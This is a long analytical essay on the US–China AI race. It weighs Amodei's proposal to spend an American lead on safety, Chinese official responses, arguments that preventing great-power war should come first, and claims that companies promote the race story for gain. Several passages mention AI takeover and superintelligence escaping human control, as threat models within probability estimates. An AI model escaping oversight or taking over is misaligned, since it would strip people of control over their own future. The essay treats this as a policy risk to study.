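Nobody in Washington could give Qian a figure, so Qian inferred from American policies towards China that the answer was "the larger, the better". In December 2026 Qian listed several reasons people give for thinking China is about to catch up, and found most of them weak. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but electricity cannot replace missing chips. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. No measured gap will reassure people if they can always find a new reason to feel behind.

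Anthropic's 12 to 24 months is the closest answer to how large a lead should be before companies start slowing down, but it is a target for 2028, not a point at which they would do so. A better threshold would be the time needed for the safety work, plus a margin for error in measuring the lead. Nobody knows how long that work will take, but a government could at least name a figure and revise it.

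Amodei has partly answered the objection in practice. Mowshowitz reports on thezvi that Amodei, in the second essay, treats the present lead as big enough for reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests. So the position need not mean waiting forever to spend the lead, although "reasonable precautions" could amount to very little.

How the lead grows also matters, because one way to widen it is to let AI speed up AI research. Qian lists this among the methods, but Amodei's speed limits are supposed to restrain it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that the plan requires the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. By the arithmetic above, it can do both only if China slows down more, so the policy depends heavily on restricting China.

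### Aggression abroad and dictatorship at home

A government that represses its own people might want AI mainly to stay in power, and not necessarily to attack others. Amodei's sentence about military domination describes what China would be able to do, not what it would choose to do. Bauschard doubts even the ability, because drones also require minerals, factories, engineers and trained units, which a better AI model does not supply by itself.

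Defenders can reply that a government's intentions may change after it has gained the power, and that no free press or election would restrain China's leaders if their intentions changed. Some of the dangers also require no aggression, since an AI system that escaped from a careless Chinese laboratory would not be confined to China. I think these replies justify preferring an American lead, but not Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter.

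The argument about enforcers applies to every government. An American president who wanted to defy the courts would need fewer willing soldiers and officials if AI could do their work, and the larger the American lead, the less any foreign power could do about it. Anthropic answers that democratically elected governments should be responsible for AI. Elections, courts and competition between companies make a seizure of power less likely in the United States than in a one-party state. But the pacing plan adds little protection, since its evaluators would check a company's safety practices and not the legality of a president's orders. Bauschard also raises the possibility that no government would control such systems, which Amodei fears too when he discusses safety.

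### Beijing's answer

China's government responded within two days of the first essay. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Its editorial objected to the restrictions on chips and chipmaking machines, the campaign against distillation and the tighter security for model weights, as ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU.* (2026) reports. The Global Times interpreted Amodei's plan as strangling Chinese development first and negotiating a slowdown afterwards.

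That description is hostile, but its order of events is roughly right. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* also quotes the editorial's warning that excluding China would raise the risk of loss of control. Chinese officials also fear the American lead. On the day of the editorial, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, cited the abilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems and warned of serious risks to China's critical infrastructure.

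Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked, in comments to KPBS, what cooperation with China on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's computing power. Anthropic thinks a large lead gives the United States more influence in such talks. But that influence usually comes from having something to trade, and Amodei wants to keep export controls in place during the talks. The United States would therefore have to offer something else, such as safety methods or limits on its own pace. Some cooperation has still proved possible. Amodei notes that the White House has since agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline does not slow AI development in either country.

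The policy may also make the rival try harder. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) describes a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu expected AI to match his own specialist work within a year, but kept building it because he thought other companies would do so anyway, and because he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. One blog post cannot show how common this feeling is. An attack would be a more serious response. Bauschard cites a warning that Beijing might act against Taiwan or American AI projects if it thought the United States was about to gain a lasting advantage.

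### The charge that slowing down helps China

American critics make the opposite complaint. Leavy calls the plan a gift to China, and Trump described the calls for a slowdown as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. In remarks quoted by 80,000 Hours, David Sacks said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". Administration officials already saw Anthropic as a drag on the country's lead before the essays appeared, as Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*.

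Amodei concedes part of this. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too. His answer is that democracies should slow down by no more than their lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues instead that safety rules would delay development too little to affect the race. This works for rules about testing and reporting, but not for a deliberate one-year delay, which is meant to slow development.

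The upper limit on a slowdown depends on the length of the lead, which officials could overestimate. If they believed the lead was nine months and slowed down by that much, but it was really six, American companies would end up three months behind. Aschenbrenner's advice to use only part of the lead is safer for this reason, but it also leaves less time for safety than the full lead would.

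## The case for putting the prevention of great-power war first

Some people judge an AI policy first by whether it makes a war between great powers more likely. They can agree that Chinese dominance would be bad and still oppose a race, because they think a war would be worse. People who want speed, and people who want a lead so that there is time for safety work, instead judge a policy mainly by who ends up ahead.

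### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto

The classic statement of this view is *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), which the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others signed in the early years of the hydrogen bomb. In December 1954 Russell had given a BBC radio talk, "Man's Peril", on what a nuclear war would do. According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, he thought an authoritative statement by scientists would be a first step towards averting one. This led to the manifesto, which gave rise to Pugwash, a movement of scientists against nuclear war.

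The signatories wanted governments to ask how to prevent a war rather than how to win one, because no steps could any longer bring victory. A single bomb could now be 2,500 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, and its fallout could spread far beyond the target. The experts they consulted were not certain that a war would end the human race, but could not rule it out.

The Russell-Einstein Manifesto argued that banning hydrogen bombs would not be enough. Once a war began, both sides would build them again, because a side that had them would "inevitably be victorious" over one that did not. Governments would therefore have to give up war itself and accept "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". Even its small group of signatories disagreed about the terms. The physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie insisted that all countries agree to the limitations, and the geneticist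 Hermann Muller accepted disarmament only if it was balanced.

By the reasoning of the manifesto's signatories, a side would win a nuclear war if it alone could build the bomb, but nobody would win if both sides could. A country with a decisive strategic advantage in AI would be like the only side with the bomb. An advocate of speed can therefore accept the whole manifesto and still want to win the AI race. To answer this, opponents of racing have to show that trying to gain such an advantage could itself start a war.

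### Applying the argument to AI

The American editor Nathan J. Robinson applied the argument to AI in 2026, in reply to an essay by Amodei on the technology's dangers. In *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, published in Current Affairs, Robinson calls a world war in which both sides use AI "the worst possible outcome of all". Amodei had proposed an "entente" of democracies to develop powerful AI before autocracies do. The word reminds Robinson of the alliances of 1914, which drew one country after another into a local conflict.

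Robinson also argues that Americans should ask whether a country is aggressive, not whether it is authoritarian, and that by this test the United States is more dangerous than China. The distinction is useful, but it supports peace less directly than Robinson suggests, because if the United States is the more aggressive country, Chinese leaders have a good reason to race.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give a fuller account of how racing could lead to disaster. They argue that the United States could lose the race, that the race could provoke a war, and that people could lose control of superintelligence because hurried developers would spend less time on safety and share less of what they learned. The first two dangers are familiar from older arms races, but the authors think loss of control could be far worse than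 either.

A race could bring on war by leaving leaders less time to think. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American reconnaissance plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters with nuclear weapons took off to protect it. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* recounts that the pilot noticed the error and corrected course before the fighters met. Automated systems that reacted within seconds might not have left the pilot time to do so.

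AI also makes it harder for governments to know how strong they are relative to their rivals. They can count a rival's missiles but have no reliable way to measure its AI, so both sides may enter a war expecting to win.

The most serious danger comes from the fear of falling permanently behind. If AI seemed about to let one country find its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or shoot down all of its rival's missiles, the rival might attack while its nuclear weapons were still usable. This would be a preventive war, begun to stop another state from becoming stronger. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this will happen. Leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack on data centres might not stop the other side's programme, and the other side could answer with nuclear weapons. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear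 war over Cuba, and they think the danger would grow if one country's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. War could also start in a more ordinary way, through a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status is already in dispute.

Some people doubt that nuclear deterrence is so fragile. The political scientist James Fearon, for example, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. AI could also make war less likely, for instance by helping inspectors monitor arms agreements. An AI race could plausibly raise the risk of war, but nobody has measured by how much.

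### Whether war is the worst outcome

The case for putting peace first combines three logically independent claims: great-power war is the worst outcome, war makes every other AI risk harder to manage, and rivalry is the cause people can most easily change.

The claim about the worst outcome depends partly on how likely a war is. In the 80,000 Hours profile, the researcher Stephen Clare puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three. There have been about two such wars per century over the past 500 years, or a 2 percent chance each year. At that rate, there was only a 20 percent chance of avoiding one for the roughly 80 years since 1945, so something may have made war rarer. When Clare allows for this, the chance falls to 22 percent by 2050. The forecasting site Metaculus gave 20 percent for a third world war by then, counting only wars with more than 10 million deaths.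 Clare's final figure of one in three is a judgement that also takes account of present tensions and the possibility of mistakes.

The concern is the rare great-power war that becomes apocalyptic. Most would not, and Clare thinks the next one would probably cause fewer than a million casualties. Among 95 wars between states since 1816, the median number of battle deaths was 8,000, but a few enormous wars raised the average to 334,000. A country that starts a war cannot know in advance how large it will become.

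Researchers disagree about how far this pattern extends. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a statistical model to the same wars, and it implied that any given war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing everyone. With 50 wars in a century, the risk comes to about 1.5 percent. Clare thought that was too high, because leaders would have strong reasons to stop before that point, and settled on a range of 0.025 to 1 percent for an extinction-level war this century. *Can a war cause human extinction?* objects that such models often exaggerate the chance of extreme events, because very large wars usually become rarer faster than the models predict. In reply, Clare conceded that the earlier estimates were very likely too high.

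The philosopher Toby Ord has also been cautious in rating the existential risk from nuclear war, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. In the 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord did not rate this risk higher, partly because scientists knew of no way in which an all-out war with the arsenals of the time would kill everyone. But in *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord expects those arsenals to grow and thinks nuclear risk has risen since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

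War is probably not the worst outcome AI could bring, because a superintelligence that escaped human control might kill everyone, and most wars would not. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a great war is the most likely of the very worst outcomes, though anyone who thinks loss of control is likely would dispute that.

### Whether war makes other AI risks harder to manage

Ord asks how much existential risk from all causes would fall if great-power war were no longer possible this century. Public health researchers can similarly ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked, even though smoking is a cause of many diseases and not a disease itself. Ord's main argument about great-power war therefore does not require it to kill everyone.

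Ord estimates that great-power war accounts for perhaps as much as a tenth of the total existential risk this century. He puts that total at about one in six, so a tenth would be about 1.7 percentage points. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* gives the figure as more than one percentage point, which is much larger than the risk from asteroids, volcanoes and all other natural causes together. These are Ord's considered guesses, not calculations from data. They also cover more than Clare's estimate of a 0.05 to 2 percent chance that war itself seriously damages the long-term future, because Ord includes the way war makes other dangers worse.

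In an endnote to *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill puts the chance that AI with the wrong goals takes over this century at about 3 percent, and says most of that risk comes from scenarios with a hot or cold war between great powers. Scientific American's *‘Longtermism’ Movement Misses the Importance of War* complains that MacAskill still gives war too little attention.

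The words "or cold" make the statement much weaker evidence than it seems. If the chance of a cold war this century were 70 percent, about 70 percent of any unrelated risk would also fall during a cold war. To show that rivalry causes the risk, MacAskill would need to compare the chance of an AI takeover with and without rivalry. The statement also depends on the 3 percent figure. Someone who thinks AI would be very hard to control even in a peaceful world would expect most of the danger to remain after the rivalry ended.

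The history of the Cold War supports the general point better than these figures do. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but the global stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons for decades after signing a treaty against them in 1972, and accidental releases killed dozens of people. Tension can also stop governments from cooperating on unrelated problems. In 2022, China withdrew from climate talks with the United States to protest American conduct towards Taiwan.

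In AI, the equivalent would be a government that skipped safety tests or kept dangerous failures secret because a rival might benefit. This could happen without a war, so it is an argument for reducing hostility, and preventing war is only part of that. Peace between governments would not remove all the pressure. Ord describes a race since 2023 among the largest companies on Earth, and they would still compete for customers.

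### Whether rivalry is the easiest cause to change

Robinson blames the race largely on the way people such as Amodei think, and wants the United States to work with China and strengthen the United Nations. If hostile thinking is the cause, leaders could begin to change it at once. Rendall and colleagues are also hopeful, because they don't think China is clearly racing to superintelligence yet, so the United States might avoid a race by not provoking one.

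Clare is much less hopeful. Clare's best guess in the 80,000 Hours profile is that reducing the chance of great-power conflict is at least 10 times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe, by the same amount. This is partly because scholars still disagree about basic questions, such as when deterrence works. Many thousands of people also work on preventing war, so the easy improvements may be gone. But less tension would reduce several risks at once (Clare counts five, including those from AI, nuclear weapons and biological weapons), so the advantage of working on a specific risk shrinks from about ten times to about two.

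Clare calls this estimate very rough, and it is meant for individuals choosing a career. A president has far more influence over relations with China than a new diplomat. But even a president controls only one side of the rivalry, and voters or a crisis over Taiwan may reduce that control.

Some dangers of rivalry may be easier to reduce than rivalry itself. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent people from using nuclear weapons without authority. The Americans could want Soviet weapons locked without trusting the Soviet government. Rendall and colleagues think countries could likewise share methods for controlling AI, since no state benefits when its rival loses control of superintelligence. Such examples suggest that rivalry is not the easiest cause to change, though they don't settle whether broader agreements are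 possible. But to make their case, people who put peace first need only show that a government can avoid making the rivalry worse.

### Weighing dominance against war

Suppose a government is willing to trade the risk of domination by a rival against the risk of great-power war. In an invented example, the country faces a 10 percent chance of each if it does not race. Racing cuts the chance of domination to 5 percent but raises the chance of war to 12 percent.

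Racing therefore lowers the probability of dominance by five percentage points and raises the probability of war by two. If D is the harm from dominance and W is the harm from war, racing is worthwhile when 0.05 × D is greater than 0.02 × W, or when dominance is more than 0.4 times as bad as war. On these figures, even someone who thinks war is twice as bad as dominance should favour racing.

The answer is sensitive to all four probabilities. Each row after the first changes one of them:

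| Assumption | Chance of dominance, without and with racing | Chance of war, without and with racing | How bad dominance must be, compared with war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 10% and 5% | 10% and 12% | 0.4 times |
| Holding back is riskier | 15% and 5% | 10% and 12% | 0.2 times |
| Racing does less to stop the rival | 10% and 8% | 10% and 12% | 1 time |
| War is likelier even without racing | 10% and 5% | 11% and 12% | 0.2 times |
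| Racing provokes the rival more | 10% and 5% | 10% and 15% | 1 time |

Whether a country should race depends on how much racing changes each probability. If the chance of war rose from 30 to 32 percent instead of from 10 to 12, the answer would still be 0.4. An estimate such as Clare's one in three therefore shows that war deserves attention, but not whether a country should race.

The simple version leaves out two effects that count against racing. Racing might make wars more destructive, because both sides would have better weapons. If it made the average war 20 percent worse, the threshold would rise from 0.4 to 0.88. Racing might also make loss of control more likely. If it added one percentage point to that risk, and loss of control were twice as bad as war, the threshold would be 0.8 even if wars were no more destructive. With both effects, the threshold would be 1.28, and racing would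 be worthwhile only if dominance were worse than war. An advocate of speed could answer that a careless rival in the lead would also raise the risk of loss of control, which would lower the threshold.

### Whether strength prevents war

Amodei, quoted in Current Affairs, thinks the way to answer threats from autocracies is to "match and outclass" them militarily. If strength deters attack, racing might lower the chance of both war and dominance, and there would be no need to choose between preventing one and preventing the other. The long peace since 1945 gives this view some support. Nuclear deterrence is one plausible reason for that peace, although trade, democracy and international institutions may also have helped.

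The claim that strength prevents war is most convincing for defensive strength and least convincing for an attempt to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Nuclear deterrence works when each side can still retaliate after an attack, so neither gains by striking first. AI that helped a country protect its own missiles and communications would preserve this balance, but a system that could destroy its rival's missiles would end it, and the rival would have a reason to act before that system was ready.

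Aschenbrenner expected the United States to use its lead as leverage to negotiate a safety agreement. Rendall and colleagues reply that this would work only if China let the United States reach superintelligence rather than start a preventive war. The United States would then have to frighten China into an agreement or disarm it without unacceptable losses. It would also have to care about safety once it had won, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

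### Whether putting peace first invites threats

A rival that knows a country will concede anything to avoid war can keep demanding more. It could demand Taiwan, then control over chip factories elsewhere, and threaten war each time. This is the danger in Jervis's deterrence model. A strict rule that peace always comes first would also forbid any policy that raised the chance of war even slightly, however much it reduced the chance of dominance.

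People who put peace first can answer that surrendering to threats makes war more likely in the long run. A government that wanted the lowest chance of war over several decades would therefore keep forces strong enough to resist an attack and refuse some demands, giving up only the attempt to dominate. The manifesto's signatories were not neutral between East and West either, and asked only that war not decide the dispute.

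The answer works, but it makes the position a less clear guide to policy. Once the position allows a country to arm itself for the sake of peace, officials can defend almost any AI project as deterrence. Chip restrictions, for example, might prevent China from gaining the power to start a war, or they might convince its leaders that they must act before they fall further behind.

### Whether lasting tyranny would be as bad as war

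During the Cold War, the slogan "Better dead than Red" meant that defeat by communism was worse than the risk of nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues quote the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that officials in an AI race could similarly decide that losing to a rival is worse than the risk of losing control of AI. Each additional country that took that risk would increase the chance of disaster.

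The slogan cannot simply be dismissed as fanaticism. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord says that "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime has enslaved people everywhere, could also destroy humanity's potential. If dominance meant a permanent regime of this kind, it could well be as bad as a great war. In that case, racing would be worth the added risk on the original figures above.

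Defeat in an AI race might not lead to such a regime, however. Suppose, again for illustration, that one in four cases of rival dominance ends in permanent world tyranny as bad as war, and that the other three do little harm. Dominance is then on average only about a quarter as bad as war, which is below the threshold of 0.4. But most great-power wars would also be much less destructive than the worst one, so the average harm from war is lower too, and the comparison is close again.

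Racing can also produce the tyranny it is supposed to prevent. An American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator in the United States, and an authoritarian country that won a great war could use digital surveillance to keep its power around the world. Officials who chose to race would be gambling on behalf of billions of people in other countries who had no say. People living under tyranny have sometimes overthrown it, whereas extinction is permanent. This argument is weaker if AI lets a regime rule without human enforcers.

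## The case that the race is promoted by those who gain from it

Some critics think the AI race is largely a story that American companies, defence officials and politicians tell because it brings them money, contracts or lighter regulation. The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made this case in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes at length.

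Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that almost nobody outside the West describes AI as a race for global dominance. The race that does exist is mainly between American companies trying to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as people). Many who promote the story of a race with China gain investment, permissive rules or political influence from it.

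This argument combines a claim about China with a claim about motives. If China is not racing, premise 1 of the national-competition argument is false. The motives of American companies might explain why people believe premise 1, but they cannot show that it is false.

### Whether China is in the same race

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim developed the argument in *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026). Lu sets out much of their evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's AI Plus initiative never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. A serious state-led attempt at AGI would require gathering the country's computing power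 into one project, which the government has not done. The Chinese AI company Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

This is good evidence that China has no open crash programme for superintelligence. It is weaker evidence about what Chinese leaders want, because a country short of advanced chips might spend less on AGI even if its leaders badly wanted to build it first. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also say they are pursuing AGI.

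In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, describes similar reasoning about competition in Beijing. He recounts that Gao Wen wrote in the official People's Daily that AI was the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". In 2023, Chinese regulators dropped a plan to make companies obtain a licence before offering any generative AI service, though they kept strict controls on content. Abiri admits that the evidence on China is circumstantial, because its officials make policy in private.

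The most defensible version of Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is therefore the narrow one that China competes with the United States over industry, chips and influence, but its government shows little public sign of racing to be first to superintelligence. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin similarly accepts that the competition is real but questions the idea of a finish line that gives the winner a permanent advantage.

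### How companies have used the appeal

American companies began citing Chinese competition soon after China published its national AI plan in 2017. The examples below come from Transformer and the AI Now Institute.

| Date | Who made the appeal | What they said | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding |
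| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | Restrictions would make America fall behind Chinese companies | Rules on technology such as facial recognition |
| 2022 | Technology companies and their allies | America was in an AI arms race with China | A package of antitrust reforms |
| 2024 | A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | The bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | California's SB 1047, which would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models |
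| January 2025 | Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, a defence contractor | "America Must Win the AI War" | Wang's five-point plan for the new president |

Altman made the 2017 appeal privately to US intelligence officials, according to a New Yorker report that Lu cites. One official later concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch".

In early 2025, the Trump administration asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI's submission of 13 March mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every policy proposal. OpenAI used the rivalry to argue for faster data centre construction, more government use of AI, and looser copyright limits on training data. It also argued that state laws could harm the country's competitiveness and security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models.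 Anthropic asked the government to remove obstacles to rapid deployment, but Abiri notes that it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

Industry-funded groups took the same message to voters through advertising and election spending. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group, warned in television and Facebook ads in 2025 that America was in an AI race and had to protect its competitive edge. Meta had by then given the group more than $85 million, and its earlier ads had called AI regulation "pro-China legislation", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*. In August 2025, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that may spend unlimited sums on elections). It raised over $100 million for the 2026 midterms to support candidates who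 favour the industry's agenda and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two super PACs of its own.

### The moratorium on state laws

The most ambitious use of the race argument was an attempt to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years. The House of Representatives passed the moratorium on 22 May 2025 as part of a large budget bill.

*The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026), collects statements from supporters of the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The leader of a technology trade group called the moratorium "important in the race against China". A lobbyist said that a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow America down, and advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand. The Senate rejected the moratorium before Trump signed the budget bill in July. In September, Representative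 Michael Baumgartner introduced a bill for a temporary version (Common Dreams, *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*).

Companies can fairly complain about having to follow many different state laws, and they could do so even if China had no AI industry. A single federal law could remove the inconsistency while keeping safety rules. A ban on state laws would also remove it, but would leave companies with fewer rules unless Congress wrote its own. The appeal to China made it easier to present these two remedies as the same.

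### What the lobbying record shows

The timing of these appeals suggests self-interest. The AI Now Institute found that companies often invoked the arms race when they were trying to hold off regulation, including a federal data protection law and a bill on AI accountability. They later also asked for subsidies and other direct support.

The companies' wording also suggests self-interest, because they draw opposite conclusions from the same rivalry. Nvidia, which sells chips, says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world" and calls export controls misguided. Anthropic, whose Chinese competitors need those chips, wants tighter controls. Each company's proposal for beating China matches its commercial interest. The disagreement also counts against the idea of a single industry campaign, since a policy based on the race can deprive some American companies of a large market.

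Officials and investors also gain. The Defense Department's request for AI funding more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, and the department awarded Scale AI a $249 million contract in 2022. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that the free world's survival was at stake, then started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres. The fund now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

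None of this proves that anyone is lying. A person who sincerely expected AI to transform the world would also invest in chips. Lu accepts that some advocates are true believers, and Rendall and colleagues think that some probably believe their own story while others may be inflating the threat. Some evidence even suggests sincerity. President Biden's senior officials talked in public about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but in background conversations they told Axios reporters that every move was meant to keep China from winning. If China had been merely a public excuse, they would have had less reason to stress it more in private than in public.

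There is also little evidence of how well the appeal works. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Lu that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulation change their attitude when he brings up China. But Andreessen is not a neutral judge of his own persuasiveness, and the Senate rejected the moratorium despite hearing the argument. Opponents of SB 1047 also relied on ordinary economic arguments about innovation. To measure the effect of the China appeal, researchers would have to compare similar bills whose opponents did and did not use it.

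### The reply that an interested party can be right

A race with China can be real even if OpenAI gains from it, just as floods happen even though companies that sell flood barriers profit from the fear of them. Rejecting a claim because of who makes it is a fallacy, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's critics can fairly object whenever someone offers a list of donations instead of evidence about China.

Self-interest does make a claim weaker evidence, however. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 95 percent chance AI companies would warn about China if its government were racing to superintelligence, and an 80 percent chance if it were not. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should raise the probability of a race only from 50 to about 54 percent after hearing the warning. A warning deserves more weight when it comes from someone who would lose by giving it. The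 best response to a company's warning is therefore to look for evidence from other sources rather than assume the warning is false.

An advocate's stake in the race matters most when outsiders cannot check the facts. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry to groups in earlier arms races that had privileged access to information and exaggerated foreign threats. An AI company knows far more than a senator about its unreleased models and can describe its lead over China as comfortable or fragile depending on what it wants.

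Critics of the race have affiliations too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving. That foundation is concerned with global catastrophes, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links to Anthropic. An official in Washington might dismiss Abiri for working at a Chinese university. Rejecting the critics' arguments because of these affiliations would be as lazy as rejecting OpenAI's because it wants data centres.

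### Abiri's three premises

Abiri avoids the problem of motives by accepting the race for the sake of argument. He asks whether a country would become more secure by giving up safety rules in order to win, a bargain he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". For the bargain to make sense, three things must be true:

1. Durable lead: a burst of speed produces a technological gap that rivals cannot quickly close.
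2. Low drag: safety rules slow companies enough to matter, so removing them makes the country much faster.
3. Net security benefit: arriving first makes the country safer by more than hasty, lightly regulated AI makes it less safe.

The name "low drag" is confusing, because the premise is that rules cause considerable drag.

Abiri cites Stanford University's AI Index as evidence against a durable lead. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. These figures show that Chinese companies can catch up with a given level of ability, but they may exaggerate how close the companies are overall, because scores on any test converge as models approach full marks.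 A supporter of speed could also conclude the opposite from them, that a country whose lead disappears within months must keep developing AI quickly to stay ahead.

Abiri argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty about legal requirements and liability. Much of the research on how regulation affects competitiveness concerns environmental rules, and one review found that the effects were generally small. Like Astral Codex Ten's argument, Abiri's applies to rules on testing and disclosure, not to a deliberate halt.

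Against the third premise, Abiri argues that deregulation creates dangers at home. Without rules on disclosure and liability, hostile governments can more easily use AI for propaganda and cyberattacks. As models improve, they could help small groups make biological weapons, and in the longer run companies in a hurry might release AGI that nobody can control. These dangers remain even when the United States is ahead. But American rules would not cover a Chinese model that anyone can download, so Abiri's case is strongest for dangers that come mainly from American systems.

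The three premises overlap with premises 2 to 4 of the national-competition argument. Abiri's argument is harder to answer than an accusation of bad faith, because even someone certain that China is racing can reject the Regulation Sacrifice.

### Whether anyone could win

Politicians who promise to win the race seldom say what winning would involve. The Intercept (2019) asked how the United States would "beat" China, and at what. Arbel and Tokson argue that military competition in AI has no finish line. The leader could make its advantage permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it into lasting submission. Officials who intend any of these should say so, because few voters would recognise them as winning a race.

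Arbel and Tokson also argue that a country that speeds up its AI development can speed up its rival's. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release proved that the approach worked at scale, and other companies turned to it. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model. If American companies do the expensive exploratory research and Chinese companies follow, faster American progress means China gets the same technology sooner.

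Some technological leads last. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where leaders have stayed ahead for decades because their advantage lies in factories, capital and skills that are hard to write down. AI also depends on chips and data centres, not only on ideas that spread easily. Self-improving AI is a harder case, since a small lead might grow until nobody could close it. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this, but Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

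One reason to worry about a false story of a race is that the security dilemma could make it come true. A Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said that the opening line of the White House's AI Action Plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. But if the story has already changed what both governments do, each faces a real competitor, and critics can achieve less by exposing the story's origins.

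### An experiment on the appeal

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested whether messages about the race change Americans' opinions, in a study published in 2019 and described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. They first told all participants that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some participants read nothing more, while the others read one of three short news articles:

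- A nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- An article on the risks of an arms race warned that it could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- An article on common humanity gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

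Participants then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

On average, people weakly agreed with both more military investment and cooperation. Their answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. Many did not see investment and cooperation as alternatives, and 29 percent of those who favoured cooperation also favoured more military investment. The nationalist article barely changed their views. Zhang and Dafoe report that the article quoting Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, but their discussion does not explain whether this means percentage points, a proportional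 fall or part of a point on the answer scale. The figure therefore does not show that 27 in every hundred people changed their minds.

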